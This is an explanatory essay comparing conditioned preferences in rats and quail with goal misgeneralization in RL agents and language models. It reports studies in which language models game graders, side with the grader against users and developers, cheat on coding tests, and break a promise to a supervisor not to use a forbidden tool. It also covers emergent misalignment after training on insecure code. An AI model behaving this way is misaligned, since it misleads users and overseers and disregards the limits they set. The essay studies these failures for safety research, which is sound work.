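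Salience also depends on how complicated a feature is. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as describing the training data as briefly as possible. A complicated feature takes longer to describe, so it is worth using only if it makes the data much easier to predict. The resulting reduction in description length grows with the amount of data, so their theory predicts that a network will at some point switch from a simple shortcut to a more complex feature. Their experiments followed this pattern. But the switch requires the complex feature to predict something that the shortcut gets wrong. If the shortcut is always right in training, as red is for an agent that only looks for red crosses, then on this theory more of the same data would not cause the switch.

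## How often must a cue and the reward come apart in training?

Reward cannot correct an agent whose shortcut always works, so training has to include some cases in which the shortcut fails. In experiments with simple games, the share needed has ranged from one in ten to one in 100,000, depending on the game and on how researchers chose the training levels.

### The first demonstrations

In the coin game of Langosco and colleagues, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level during training, and the agent learned to run there whether or not the coin was present. To test what it was heading for, the researchers made the wall at that end permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times and went through it every time, which suggests that it had learned to move right rather than to reach the wall. The part of the agent that estimates future reward had learned a different proxy, since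 its estimates were highest next to the wall, with or without a coin there.

In another game, the agent earned points for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so almost every key led to a reward. The test levels had twice as many keys as chests, so half the keys were useless, but the agent still went out of its way to collect them all before opening the last chest. Occasionally it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the key icons in the corner of the screen, which only showed how many keys it had.

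The wrong goal can also emerge when training contains the information needed to rule it out. Shah and colleagues built a game in which an agent earned a point for each apple and lost one whenever a monster caught it. It could also pick up shields, which destroyed monsters but earned no points. Some agents trained on games of 25 steps, during which monsters were almost always present. In games of 200 steps, these agents destroyed the monsters early and then kept collecting shields, which left them with fewer apples, even though only apples had earned them points in training. Agents that trained on games of 100 steps, long enough to include periods without monsters, did not make this mistake. The 25-step games lacked situations in which collecting shields lowered the agent's score.

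### Distinguishing levels

In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, published in July 2025, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues defined such situations precisely. A level is one layout of a game, such as one maze. Given a true goal and a proxy goal:

- A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is best for the proxy goal is also best for the true goal.
- A level is distinguishing if some policy that is best for the proxy goal earns less true reward than the best possible policy, by more than a margin C.

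Suppose the true goal is to reach a piece of cheese in a maze and the proxy is to reach the top left corner. A level is distinguishing only if pursuing the two goals leads to different rewards. If the cheese is in that corner, the level is non-distinguishing. If the cheese is elsewhere, the level is usually distinguishing, but not if walls block every path to it. In that case no policy earns any reward, so an agent that goes to the corner does no worse than any other.

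Training rarely finds the best possible policy, so the theory allows for some error. Let α be the share of training levels that are distinguishing, and let the reward in each level lie between 0 and 1. Suppose that training can end with any policy whose average reward is within ε of the best possible average. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that if α ≤ ε, at least one of these policies pursues the proxy goal in every level. The proof compares that policy with the best one:

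1. In the non-distinguishing levels, it loses nothing, by definition.
2. In the distinguishing levels, it loses at most 1 per level.
3. Its average loss is therefore at most α, which is within the tolerated error.

If the cheese is in the corner in 990 of 1,000 solvable training mazes, and reaching it earns one point, an agent that always goes to the corner and stays there averages 0.99 points per maze. Training that accepts any average within 0.01 of the best can produce either this agent or one that goes to the cheese. If the cheese is never in the corner after training, the agent that goes to the corner earns almost nothing.

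The size of the loss matters as well as how often it occurs. By the same arithmetic, if the agent lost half a point instead of a whole one for going to the wrong place, it could do so in 2% of the mazes and still average within 0.01 of the best score. How well training can detect the mistake depends on the share of levels in which the cue and the reward are in different places, multiplied by the points lost in each.

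*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) includes a proof that if two goals have the same best policies throughout training, an agent can be optimal there and still pursue the wrong goal elsewhere. So if neither the cue nor the reward ever occurs without the other in training, even perfect training can't rule out the wrong goal. The proof doesn't show that this outcome is likely.

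### Training on the worst cases

An alternative is to judge an agent by its worst levels instead of its average. Its regret in a level is

regret = best possible reward in that level − reward the agent earns

In the 1,000 mazes, the agent that always goes to the corner has an average regret of 0.01. But its regret is 1 in each of the 10 mazes where the cheese is elsewhere, and it would still be 1 if there were only one such maze. Minimax regret training, which minimizes the worst-case regret, would therefore rule out this agent however rare those mazes were.

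Abdel Sadek and colleagues also proved this in general. An agent that can see the whole level could in principle act perfectly in every level, so the lowest possible worst-case regret is zero. If training brings worst-case regret down to ε or less, the agent's average regret is also at most ε for every mix of levels, including the mix it meets after training. The guarantee is weaker if the agent cannot see everything that matters.

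The researchers also tried training on the levels where the agent scored lowest, but the stored training levels filled up with mazes in which no agent could reach the cheese. These unsolvable mazes made up about 80% of the store in most versions of the experiment, compared with about 18% of ordinary mazes, and the resulting agents performed badly everywhere. Choosing levels by regret avoids this problem because an unsolvable maze has a low score but no regret.

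A program cannot check every possible level. One method, prioritized level replay, samples levels, keeps those with the highest estimated regret and trains the agent on them repeatedly. Another, ACCEL, also edits the stored levels, for example by adding a wall or moving the starting point. Both need an estimate of the best possible reward in a level, for which they can use the highest score the agent has achieved there. For comparison, the researchers also calculated the true best score from the layout of each maze, which is rarely possible in a real task.

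### The thresholds

The researchers trained agents in three maze games, varying the share of distinguishing levels from 0.001% to 10%, with 0% and 100% for comparison. They then tested the agents on levels that were nearly all distinguishing. Ordinary training drew levels at random from a fixed mix.

| Game | True goal | Proxy goal | Share at which ordinary training succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the corner | About 10% |
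| Cheese on a dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | About 1% |
| Keys and chests | Open chests | Collect keys as well | About 10% |

Below these shares, the agents still did well in levels that didn't distinguish the proxy from the intended goal, and they competently pursued the proxy in levels that did. They therefore failed because they had learned the wrong goal, not because they lacked skill.

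In the coin game, Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels greatly reduced goal misgeneralization. They did not try a smaller share, which might also have worked.

Choosing levels by regret usually lowered the threshold. With the cheese in the corner, every regret-based method succeeded when 1% of levels were distinguishing, and some succeeded with fewer. The strongest combination, ACCEL with the true best scores, worked in all three games at every nonzero share tested, down to one level in 100,000. When a rare distinguishing level appeared, the agent's regret was high, so the level stayed in the store. ACCEL could then make similar levels, which gave the agent much more practice where its proxy failed.

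The practical estimate of regret failed in the game with keys and chests, where ACCEL did worse than ordinary training. The distinguishing levels had ten keys and only three chests, so an agent was unlikely to score highly by chance. Its best score so far was therefore well below the maximum, which made its regret look small, and ACCEL passed over the levels that would have helped most. Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, also report that existing estimates miss challenging levels. They propose an estimate that finds more of them, but they aimed to improve performance in general, and we don't yet know whether it would prevent this failure.

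The regret-based methods also failed when the share was zero, because they had no distinguishing level to select. In the main experiments, ACCEL's edits could not turn a non-distinguishing level into a distinguishing one. When the researchers let the edits move the cheese anywhere, the agents learned the right goal even when training started with no distinguishing levels. This works only if the edits can change the relevant feature and the reward is correct in the new levels.

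### Why the threshold moves

The dish was an unusually conspicuous proxy. The agent sees each maze as a stack of grids, each marking one kind of thing, and the researchers marked the cheese in one grid and the dish in six. When they marked the dish in only one grid, even ordinary training was fairly resistant to the wrong goal with just a small share of mazes separating the dish from the cheese. Adding grids for the dish made ordinary training more vulnerable, which fits Brown and Young's finding that noticeable features have more influence on what an agent pursues. The extra grids affected the regret-based methods much less.

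Longer training also helps, but only up to a point. With the dish, ordinary training gradually stopped producing the wrong goal when it continued past the usual 200 million steps and one level in 1,000 was distinguishing. When distinguishing levels were rarer, even 1.5 billion steps of ordinary training did not match what most regret-based methods achieved in 200 million. The theorem suggests that longer training should help because it normally reduces the remaining error.

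If time matters, the number of informative cases may be as important as their share. Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, studied this with small language models in a puzzle game. A key usually opens a chest, but sometimes the lock has changed and only another tool works. After two failures with the key, switching tools is the better choice. The researchers controlled how often the models saw this switch before reinforcement learning began.

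When the models had been shown the switch in at most one in 232 such decisions, none of 90 training runs learned it. With four or eight times as much training at the one-in-232 rate, 15 of 20 runs did. The training method compares a group of attempts at the same puzzle, and it can teach the switch only if at least one attempt in the group switches and wins. The expected number of groups with such an attempt predicted success well. A run had a 10% chance of learning to switch when the expected number was about 10, a 50% chance when it was 35, and a 90% chance when it was 80.

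Those numbers apply to one puzzle and one family of training methods, and the models failed to adopt a rare action rather than pursuing a wrong goal. But an agent with a wrong goal may face the same obstacle, because a maze with the cheese away from the corner can teach the agent to seek cheese only if it sometimes reaches the cheese.

The distance between the cue and the reward also matters. Shah and colleagues repeated the coin experiment with coins spread evenly over the last 20% of each level, and their agents learned to find coins anywhere. They placed the coins at intervals of 10% of the level's length, so about two-thirds would have been before the end, but by no more than 20% of the level's length. Frequent small separations therefore worked in that game, as rare large ones had for Langosco's team. Small separations worked less well in a maze where Langosco and colleagues varied the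 position of the cheese within a region in one corner. The agent kept using the corner as a proxy for the cheese until the region was quite large.

### Exceptions in the rat experiments

Kippin's almond experiment tested only the two extremes in rats. Males came to prefer almond-scented females when scent and receptivity always went together, but not when the two were unrelated. Somewhere in between, exceptions become common enough to prevent the preference. The scent and jacket experiments did not vary the share of exceptions in small steps, so they cannot show whether 1%, 10% or 40% would be enough. A less well-known study may have tested this.

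An experiment of this kind would have to separate two kinds of exception. A male can encounter the almond scent without reward, when a scented female refuses him, or reward without the scent, when an unscented female is receptive. Moving the cheese out of the corner creates both exceptions at once, because the corner is then empty and the reward is elsewhere. Males in the random group also experienced both. Experimenters could isolate the effect of reward without the scent by using only receptive females and varying how many of them smelled of almond.

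The Rescorla-Wagner rule gives a rough idea of what to expect. With the illustrative values used earlier, long training with both smells leaves the natural smell of a receptive female at a strength of 0.75 and almond at 0.25. The effect of one rewarded mating with an unscented female is then as follows:

1. The natural smell predicts 0.75 of the reward, so the gap is 0.25. With a salience of 0.3, the natural smell rises by 0.075, to 0.825.
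2. The two smells together now predict 1.075, which is more than the reward. During later matings with scented females, both lose strength until they again add up to 1.
3. Almond takes a quarter of that loss and falls from 0.25 to about 0.231.

Each such exception removes 7.5% of almond's remaining strength, so about nine would halve it if the male mated with enough scented females in between. Under this rule, any share of exceptions above zero would eventually remove the preference, and the number of exceptions would determine how soon. To test this, experimenters would need to vary the share and the total number of matings separately.

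Once a male has the preference, exceptions may do little to change it, because he loses no reward by following it. In the usual test, as Coria-Avila and colleagues describe it, both females are receptive, so he can ejaculate with whichever he chooses. This is a non-distinguishing case by the definition used for the mazes, even though the females smell different. Repeating the test would never penalize him for choosing the almond-scented female. He could still learn from ejaculating with the unscented female, but the stronger his preference, the less often he ejaculates with her.

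An agent that keeps learning can correct itself when pursuing its goal starts to reduce its reward. In another game Shah and colleagues designed, the agent earned a point for each tree it chopped down, and trees grew back faster when more were standing. It first learned to chop as fast as it could, which usually cleared the whole area and left it with almost no reward for a long time. Eventually it learned to leave enough trees standing. When the researchers changed the game so that a cleared area never regrew, the agent could not recover after clearing it.

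A male rat would face a comparable loss if he had to choose between a scented female that refused him and an unscented one that would mate with him. Kippin's males met one female at a time in training, so they never faced that choice. Repeatedly offering the choice to males that already preferred almond-scented females would show how many lost opportunities it takes to change the preference.

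## Do language models trained by reinforcement show the same patterns?

Developers train a large language model on many tasks, so a shortcut that works in one task often fails in the next. But every task has a grader that scores the model's answers, such as a program that tests its code, and a high score always accompanies the reward. A model might therefore learn to aim for whatever the grader scores highly, even when users or developers want something else. Researchers call this reward-seeking.

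*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from an intermediate version of OpenAI's o3. When a user asked for a random odd number, and a stray block of text beside the request described a grader that rewarded even numbers, the model answered 4.

### The grader against the developers

One odd answer proves little, and as long as the grader rewards what the developers intend, a reward-seeking model behaves the same as one that follows their intentions. To tell the two apart, the researchers changed what the model believed about its grader by training it on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts that described the grader's preferences as fact. Stating those preferences in the prompt might not have worked, because a capable model may disbelieve them or recognise a test.

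One copy of the model learned that the grader rewards list comprehensions, a compact way to build a list in Python, and that OpenAI's leadership wants ordinary loops. Another copy learned the reverse. The difference in how often the two copies write comprehensions measures reward-seeking.

Each story needs both halves, because a model that reads only about the grader may infer that users want the same thing and write comprehensions to please those users. In early trials, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law favoured comprehensions and reasoned that the leadership must endorse EU law.

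The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), applies this method to four checkpoints, which are copies of o3 saved at different stages of a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. On average across 14 coding tests, later checkpoints sided more with the grader against users, against OpenAI's leadership and against a fictional EU law. The model's responses changed much less in conflicts that did not involve the grader, so it had not simply become more responsive to authority. The increase was clear in two of the four main tests, but results were mixed in the other two.

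Another experiment tested whether a model would stay honest when honesty prevented it from finishing a task. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, but could complete its assignment only by using it. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing and the leadership wants honesty | Believes the reverse |
|---|---|---|
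| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late checkpoint already broke its promise at close to the 87% rate before learning from the documents. Documents about a grader that rewards finishing therefore changed the rate little, while documents about a grader that rewards honesty changed it a lot. This would make sense if the late checkpoint already assumed that graders reward finished tasks.

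The method seems mostly sound. Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of an open model, gpt-oss-120b: one to please the grader, one the user and one the leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version had been trained to please. On the other three tests, the version trained to please users appeared to lean slightly towards the grader, perhaps because gpt-oss-120b already leaned that way before this training.

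It is less clear how general the o3 result is. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate it on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, but did not find the effect. Olmo 3 may have had too little reinforcement learning, or too few kinds of task, but we can't tell which from one failed replication. For now, the evidence that reward-seeking grows during an ordinary training run comes mainly from o3.

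The late o3 checkpoint also differs from a rat that keeps pursuing a lever after the sugar water has lost its appeal. It switched coding styles when its beliefs about the grader changed, which looks more like goal tracking than sign tracking. The experiment does not show whether the model wanted the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding further changes to its behaviour. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that high reward on the current task is only one of several similar things such a model might want.

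### Why varied training may favour the grader

A trait can spread during training even if the grader ignores it. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes this with the Price equation, which biologists use to track how selection changes the average of a trait. Leaving out changes that do not come from selection, it is

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄

Here, z is 1 for an answer with the trait and 0 for one without it, and w is the factor by which training multiplies an answer's frequency. A bar means an average. The covariance, Cov(w, z), is positive if w tends to be higher for answers with the trait.

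Suppose half of a model's answers have a confident tone. The grader ignores tone, but 60% of the confident answers are correct and only 40% of the rest. If one step of training makes correct answers 10% more common relative to wrong ones, the share of confident answers rises from 50% to about 50.5%. Over many steps, confident answers can become much more common even though the grader never rewards confidence directly. In a small simulation, *Trait Hitchhiking* found that, as expected, a trait that correlated with reward became more common and one that correlated negatively became rarer.

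This resembles the pairing of almond with sexual reward, but not overshadowing. Two cues that always occur together share the credit under the Rescorla-Wagner rule, whereas two traits that always occur together both spread at the full rate under the Price equation. Traits compete only indirectly, in a way that is a little like blocking. Once nearly every answer earns the same score, the covariance between any trait and the score is close to zero, so a trait that brings early success can leave other traits little chance to spread.

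Varied training weakens the reinforcement of traits that merely accompany correct answers. If a confident tone goes with correct answers in coding but wrong ones in history, the two effects partly cancel, whereas correctly judging what the grader wants is rewarded in both. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, offers a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward.

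Varied training favors general strategies partly because they get more practice. If a model makes 1,000 attempts in one environment, a trick that works only there can gain from all 1,000. If the attempts are spread evenly over 100 environments, each local trick can gain from only ten, while a strategy that works everywhere can still gain from all 1,000. *Physics of RL* studies this in a toy model where reward-seeking starts out rare. Greater variety could make up for that rarity, and each tenfold drop in the starting probability required increasing variety by roughly the same factor each time.

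Reward-seeking is only one of the general strategies that varied training environments favour. Arithmetic and working out what the user wants also help in many environments. Reward-seeking gains an advantage over following the user's intentions when the grader makes mistakes, because a model that follows the grader then scores higher. The cases that distinguish the two goals therefore penalise the intended one, whereas in the maze with the cheese they penalised the proxy.

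Training seems to push models this way when the grader's mistakes are easy to exploit. Højmark and colleagues tested a version of gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on coding tests. Its average gap in favour of the grader was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model. In a second model that Redwood had trained to cheat, based on Kimi K2.5, the gap rose only from 2 to 15 points. Redwood judged that this model had learned cheating less thoroughly.

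If the grader makes no mistakes, more varied training environments can't remove reward-seeking, because a model that correctly anticipates the grader earns the maximum reward in every new one. Choosing tasks by regret, which worked well in the mazes, doesn't help, because regret is calculated from the reward and is always zero for a perfect reward-seeker. Developers would need evidence other than the reward, such as a test that changes the model's beliefs about the grader.

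### Traits that return with their context

The second parallel is with renewal, in which a faded response returns along with its original context. For example, people's expectation of a vibration faded, then returned when the original lighting was restored. Most of the relevant experiments on language models trained them on examples to imitate instead of with rewards, so they are evidence about how context controls a learned trait but not about what rewards reinforce.

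The background is a 2025 experiment in which Betley and others trained models on coding conversations where the assistant supplied insecure code that nobody had asked for. The models then behaved badly in conversations unrelated to code. Some praised Nazis or gave dangerous medical advice. Betley and others called this emergent misalignment.

In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found that mixing harmless examples into the training data seems to prevent misalignment under some prompts but not others. They trained GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and harmless chat. Even when 90% of the examples were insecure code, fewer than 0.4% of the model's answers to ordinary questions were misaligned. But when they added an instruction to format the answer as a Python string, a model trained on only 20% insecure code gave misaligned answers to the same questions 22.3%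 of the time.

In another experiment, the models were trained on recipes in which every fish dish contained poison and every other dish was safe. When 20% of the recipes were for fish, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to a person who was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the person was bored on a fishing trip.

In both results, the models learned a discrimination, much as Kippin's males did when an almond scent distinguished receptive females from unreceptive ones. Neither result is renewal, because no learned response had faded beforehand. To weaken the link between fish and poison, the training would need some safe fish recipes, and adding more safe chicken recipes would not help.

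A third experiment comes closer. Dubiński and colleagues trained models on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless chat. Some of these models did well on the standard questions but still misbehaved when a prompt contained coding cues. The phases follow the order of a renewal experiment, but the chat data were general requests for help, not coding tasks with secure solutions, so the link between code and bad behaviour may never have been extinguished. A better test would be to train the model on secure code under a different system prompt (the standing instructions it receives before a conversation), and then restore the original prompt.

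The behavior that returns is also unlike anything in the animal experiments. A rat's response to almond may spread to a similar smell. These models were trained on insecure code and went on to praise Nazis, which does not resemble writing insecure code but does fit the same kind of character. Calling this stimulus generalization would not explain it.

### Asking for the unwanted behaviour

Inoculation prompting is a way to limit such spread. Developers request the unwanted behaviour in the prompt during training and leave the request out afterwards. *Don’t Inoculate Everything* explains that the aim is for the model to learn the behaviour as a response to the prompt rather than as its default.

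Wichers and colleagues' *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) includes a simple demonstration. The researchers trained a model on answers that were both playful and brief, and treated brevity as the unwanted trait. When the training prompts asked for brevity, the model later showed almost as much playfulness as it did after ordinary training, and almost none of the brevity. Their account of this amounts to

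change without the prompt = k × (level of the trait in the training answers − level the prompt already brings out)

where k is the share of the change that carries over when the prompt is absent. The part in brackets works like the gap in the Rescorla-Wagner rule. If the request alone makes the model's answers brief enough, training has little left to change. The account also predicts that a prompt that brings out too much of the trait will make training reduce it, and the researchers saw a case of this. Almond lost strength for the same reason when it and the natural smell together predicted more than the reward.

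This is closer to blocking than to overshadowing, because the model connects a request for brevity with brief answers before the training begins. However, Riché and Warncke (2026) point out in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* that the prompt also makes training differ from the later test. A model might learn the trait in full but show it only when something like the training prompt is present. Prompts unrelated to the trait can suppress it about as well as prompts that ask for it. Since the unrelated prompts don't bring out the trait, they can't close the gap, so they must work by lowering k.

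Prompts can still bring out some of the unwanted behaviour after inoculation. Tan and colleagues' *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) reports training a model on insecure code with a prompt that described it as a malicious, evil assistant. The model behaved normally without that prompt but misbehaved when told that it was evil. It also misbehaved under the prompt "You write secure code". That second result is hard to explain unless the training had a lasting effect, whereas a model without this training might also misbehave if told to be evil. Dubiński and colleagues likewise found that harmless prompts, and even prompts with the opposite meaning, could bring back behaviour that inoculation had suppressed. The problem was smaller but remained when the model had written its own training examples, as it does in reinforcement learning.

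Similarity to the training context helps predict which prompts will bring back the suppressed behaviour. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) compared the model's internal activity under different prompts just before it answered. Prompts that produced activity closer to that under the inoculation prompt brought back more of the behaviour, and this similarity predicted their effect better than similarity of wording did. This is the closest match with renewal so far, because both depend on a return to something like the original context.

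### What the models know before training

A sexually inexperienced rat has innate responses but few learned sexual cues. By the time a language model begins reinforcement learning, it has been trained on an enormous amount of text and already has concepts of graders, users, honesty and evil assistants, and some tendency to act on each. Documents alone could therefore change o3's behavior, whereas a rat has to smell almond to learn anything about it.

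*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* treats a model's final motivations as the product of how strongly training selects for a motivation and how likely that motivation was beforehand. The Price equation also implies that the starting likelihood matters, because a trait that appears in none of a model's answers has no covariance with reward. Training therefore cannot make that trait more common, however much reward it would earn. Theories of conditioning describe how existing cues gain strength, but they explain much less about a learner that can infer from an article what will be rewarded.

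Different pretraining data does not always produce different behaviour, though. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* compared three models with 6.9 billion parameters, two of which had undergone pretraining meant to make them better aligned. After training that induces emergent misalignment, all three gave misaligned answers about 7% of the time, and strong inoculation reduced this to 0.2% or 0.3% in each.

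## Is a conditioned preference a misgeneralized goal?

Some conditioned preferences come close to being misgeneralized goals, but none of the experiments fits the definition completely. The people who first compared human sexuality with AI training were mostly thinking about whether human desires match what natural selection favoured, not about rats or quail. Their disagreements also affect how we should interpret the animal experiments.

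### Failed generalization or surprising success?

An older version of the comparison uses contraception. Natural selection favoured genes that left many copies of themselves, yet people carrying those genes invented condoms. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of advanced AI, has used this to warn that training a system hard on one measure does not make the system care about that measure. Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023) also mentions condoms, but leaves open whether they are an example of goal misgeneralization or only an analogy for it.

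In 2023, Scott Alexander argued that fetishes are a more interesting failure than condom use. Condoms are too new for selection to have shaped how people respond to them, but feet are not new, so a foot fetish can't simply be the result of a changed environment. In Alexander's account, genes cannot contain a concept such as "woman", because each brain forms its own concepts as it develops. Genes can at most make a few simple features arousing, such as curves or smooth skin, and the brain must work out what kind of thing has them. Most people arrive at something close to heterosexual intercourse, but other categories also fit these features, such as latex, which is smoother than skin.

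Alexander says he has no evidence for stories like the one about latex, and he presents the comparison as partly a joke. But he draws one testable idea from it. Autistic people seem to report more fetishes than others, both in published studies and in a survey of his readers, so a tendency to focus on local detail might lead a brain to form unusual categories. He wonders whether some setting of a neural network has a similar effect.

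Beren Millidge, who writes about neuroscience and AI, drew nearly the opposite lesson in 2022. Almost everyone develops sexual desire, even though it appears around puberty, after a decade of learning that genes do not control. By Millidge's estimate, more than 95% of people mainly want the kind of sex that could produce children. People usually want sex before they have had any, and often still want it after a bad first experience, so ordinary reward learning cannot be the main source of the desire. The innate signal also seems crude, because hormones cause much of the change at puberty and spread too widely to wire up particular connections. Millidge concludes that a simple signal can reliably produce a strong drive in a brain that has already learned a great deal.

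These views are compatible, because a person can have a fetish and still want ordinary sex. Millidge explains why the usual drive appears so reliably, and Alexander explains why it sometimes attaches to something else. Millidge's estimate depends on what counts as success. One commenter replied that sex also helps people bond, so same-sex attraction might not be a failure even in evolutionary terms. Another objected that sexual desire is only a proxy for reproduction, however reliably it develops. *Highlights From The Comments On Fetishes* includes a similar objection to Alexander. A reader pointed out that display and ritual are a normal part of sex in social species, and saw little reason to call fetishes misfires.

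If Millidge is right, conditioning does not create the sexual drive, but it could still determine which cues become attached to it. The almond experiment fits this view, since Kippin's males already pursued females when training began, and the training changed only which ones they preferred.

### How could genes pick out a partner?

In *Neuroscience of human sexual attraction triggers (3 hypotheses)* (2025), Steven Byrnes considers what the innate signal might be, and how genes could build a brain that responds to a suitable partner when they cannot refer to one directly. The brainstem seems to have innate detectors for things like snakes and spiders, so it may also have some for features of a partner. Or perhaps the brain briefly simulates another person's body using the system that senses its own, which would give innate circuits information about that person's size and shape.

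Byrnes spends most of the essay on a different idea, that a sudden jump in physiological arousal while someone is paying attention to a person can itself cause attraction, especially in women. He supports it with a story from the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett, who once went on a date with a man she wasn't particularly attracted to. Her face flushed, her stomach fluttered, and she decided she was attracted to him after all. Then she went home, threw up and spent a week in bed with flu. Byrnes thinks the symptoms did cause attraction, while Barrett thinks she mistook them for attraction, and the story fits both explanations.

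Many fetishes involve things that cause this kind of arousal, such as pain, disgust, or touch on ticklish areas like the feet and neck. Alexander objects that latex and uniforms are also common fetishes but do not cause it. Byrnes says he wrote the essay quickly and without thoroughly studying earlier research.

If Byrnes is right about feet, a foot fetish may be more like a badly specified reward than a case of goal misgeneralization, because the innate circuit itself would be responding to something it did not evolve to detect. In the almond experiment, nothing suggests that the scent triggered an innate sexual response. In this respect, a conditioned preference is a better match for goal misgeneralization than a misfiring innate circuit is.

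### Is it just reinforcement?

Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, has questioned whether examples like these involve misgeneralization. Yudkowsky had pointed out that people like ice cream, although nothing like it existed when human tastes evolved. Pope replied that when a person eats ice cream, the taste triggers an innate reward, which makes the person more likely to eat it again. This is what reinforcement normally does, and anyone who knew which actions had brought reward could have predicted the result.

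Pope also rejects the idea that humans were trained in the ancestral environment and are being tested in modern life. An AI that misgeneralizes trains in one environment and then behaves differently in another, but nobody alive today trained in the ancestral environment. Each person is a new copy of the learning system and trains on modern data from the start. Pope thinks the only lesson AI developers should take from ice cream is to avoid rewarding bad actions.

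Some critics replied that selection over many generations is also a kind of training, comparable to the training of a language model, with a single conversation corresponding to a lifetime. Others pointed out that an agent that keeps learning after its release will meet situations its designers never checked. The designers will have chosen the rule that assigns rewards, but not the actions that earn them, which leaves them in much the same position as natural selection. One critic agreed that liking ice cream is not misgeneralization within a lifetime, but suggested that learning from ice cream to enjoy licking cold things, and then licking a metal pole on a freezing day, would be.

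The rats seem more like the person with the metal pole. Ice cream triggers an innate reward whenever someone eats it, but there is no sign that the almond scent does this for a rat. A male that mates with scented females and later chooses them again could be repeating a rewarded act, which would fit Pope's argument. But some of Kippin and Pfaus's males, which encountered the scent only after ejaculating, came to prefer scented females without ever mating with one. Repeating a rewarded act does not explain that preference, so these males must have learned something about the scent itself.

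### Was reproductive fitness ever a goal?

Some critics doubt that natural selection favoured any single thing that people could now be failing to pursue. One critic illustrates the point with moth breeding. Suppose a breeder who likes pale moths starts with 100 moths, which carry 120 copies of a gene variant for pale wings and 80 copies of a variant for dark wings. The breeder lets mostly pale moths breed, and they pass on 5,400 copies of the pale variant and 2,600 of the dark one. The pale variant's fitness is 5,400/120 = 45, and the dark variant's is 2,600/80 = 32.5.

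The breeder was selecting for pale wings, and fitness measures how strongly the breeder favoured them. So it would be odd to say that the breeder was selecting for fitness. In nature, the favoured trait can also change. Dark peppered moths became common in England when pollution blackened their surroundings, and pale ones became common again when the pollution fell.

On this view, selection gave people many separate desires, including a desire to raise children, and most of these still work much as they did. In a 2022 survey, 78% of people had children or wanted them. Defenders of the comparison reply that a goal can stay the same while the best way to reach it changes, just as good moves in the board game Go depend on the opponent. But a Go program receives a reward each time it wins. Byrnes notes that genetic fitness could hardly have served as a reward for the brain in the same way, because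 it becomes observable only after a person dies.

A thought experiment can avoid the question of whether selection has a goal by replacing selection with a designer. She builds the first humans, wants them to have many descendants, and gives them sensible drives such as a taste for sugar and an urge to explore. A hundred thousand years later, she finds them drinking cola and exploring video games indoors. She would be surprised by what they have come to care about, even though she designed their drives in detail. But her mistake was in the reward she chose, whereas the animal experiments concern what animals learn from a reward.

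### Updating desires too little or too much

In another 2025 essay, Byrnes distinguishes learning facts from learning what to want. Someone who hears that Kampala is the capital of Uganda learns a fact but gains no new desire, whereas someone who tries an activity and enjoys it comes to want it. If an AI's desires keep updating in this way, they will match its reward more and more closely, so the AI will also learn to exploit any mistakes in the reward.

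Stopping the updates early limits that problem but creates others. The AI keeps the desires it acquired first, which may depend on chance. It may also want something vague, such as "human flourishing", and apply the idea strangely in unfamiliar situations.

A lasting preference for almond looks like too little updating. If ejaculation is equally rewarding with either female, a male with enough experience of both should stop caring about the scent.

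Byrnes also describes how a learned reaction can prevent its own correction. If the thought of a spider makes someone's heart race, that reaction seems to confirm the fear, and even thousands of encounters with harmless spiders may not change it. A sexual cue might persist in a similar way if the arousal it causes is taken as further evidence that the cue is sexual. The quail experiments by Köksal and colleagues support this idea only partly, because a learned attraction to the terrycloth did not last in males that never copulated with it.

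### Three tests

The definition of goal misgeneralization from Shah and colleagues suggests three questions to ask about an animal:

- Does what it learned to pursue diverge from the reward?
- Does it still pursue that target competently?
- Does it continue when doing so costs it reward?

Competence matters partly because it affects which remedy works. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) points out that a better model of its world helps an agent that is making clumsy mistakes, but can make matters worse if the agent is planning towards the wrong goal.

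| Case | Diverges from the reward? | Competent? | Continues at a cost? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rat choosing a scented female | Not in the usual test | Yes | Not tested |
| Rat without its usual jacket | No sign of another target | Partly | Loses reward, but not by pursuing something else |
| Quail copulating with cloth | Yes, unless the cloth is itself rewarding | Yes, towards the cloth | Some males delay mating |
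| Quail approaching a light | Yes | Yes | Yes |

#### The scented female

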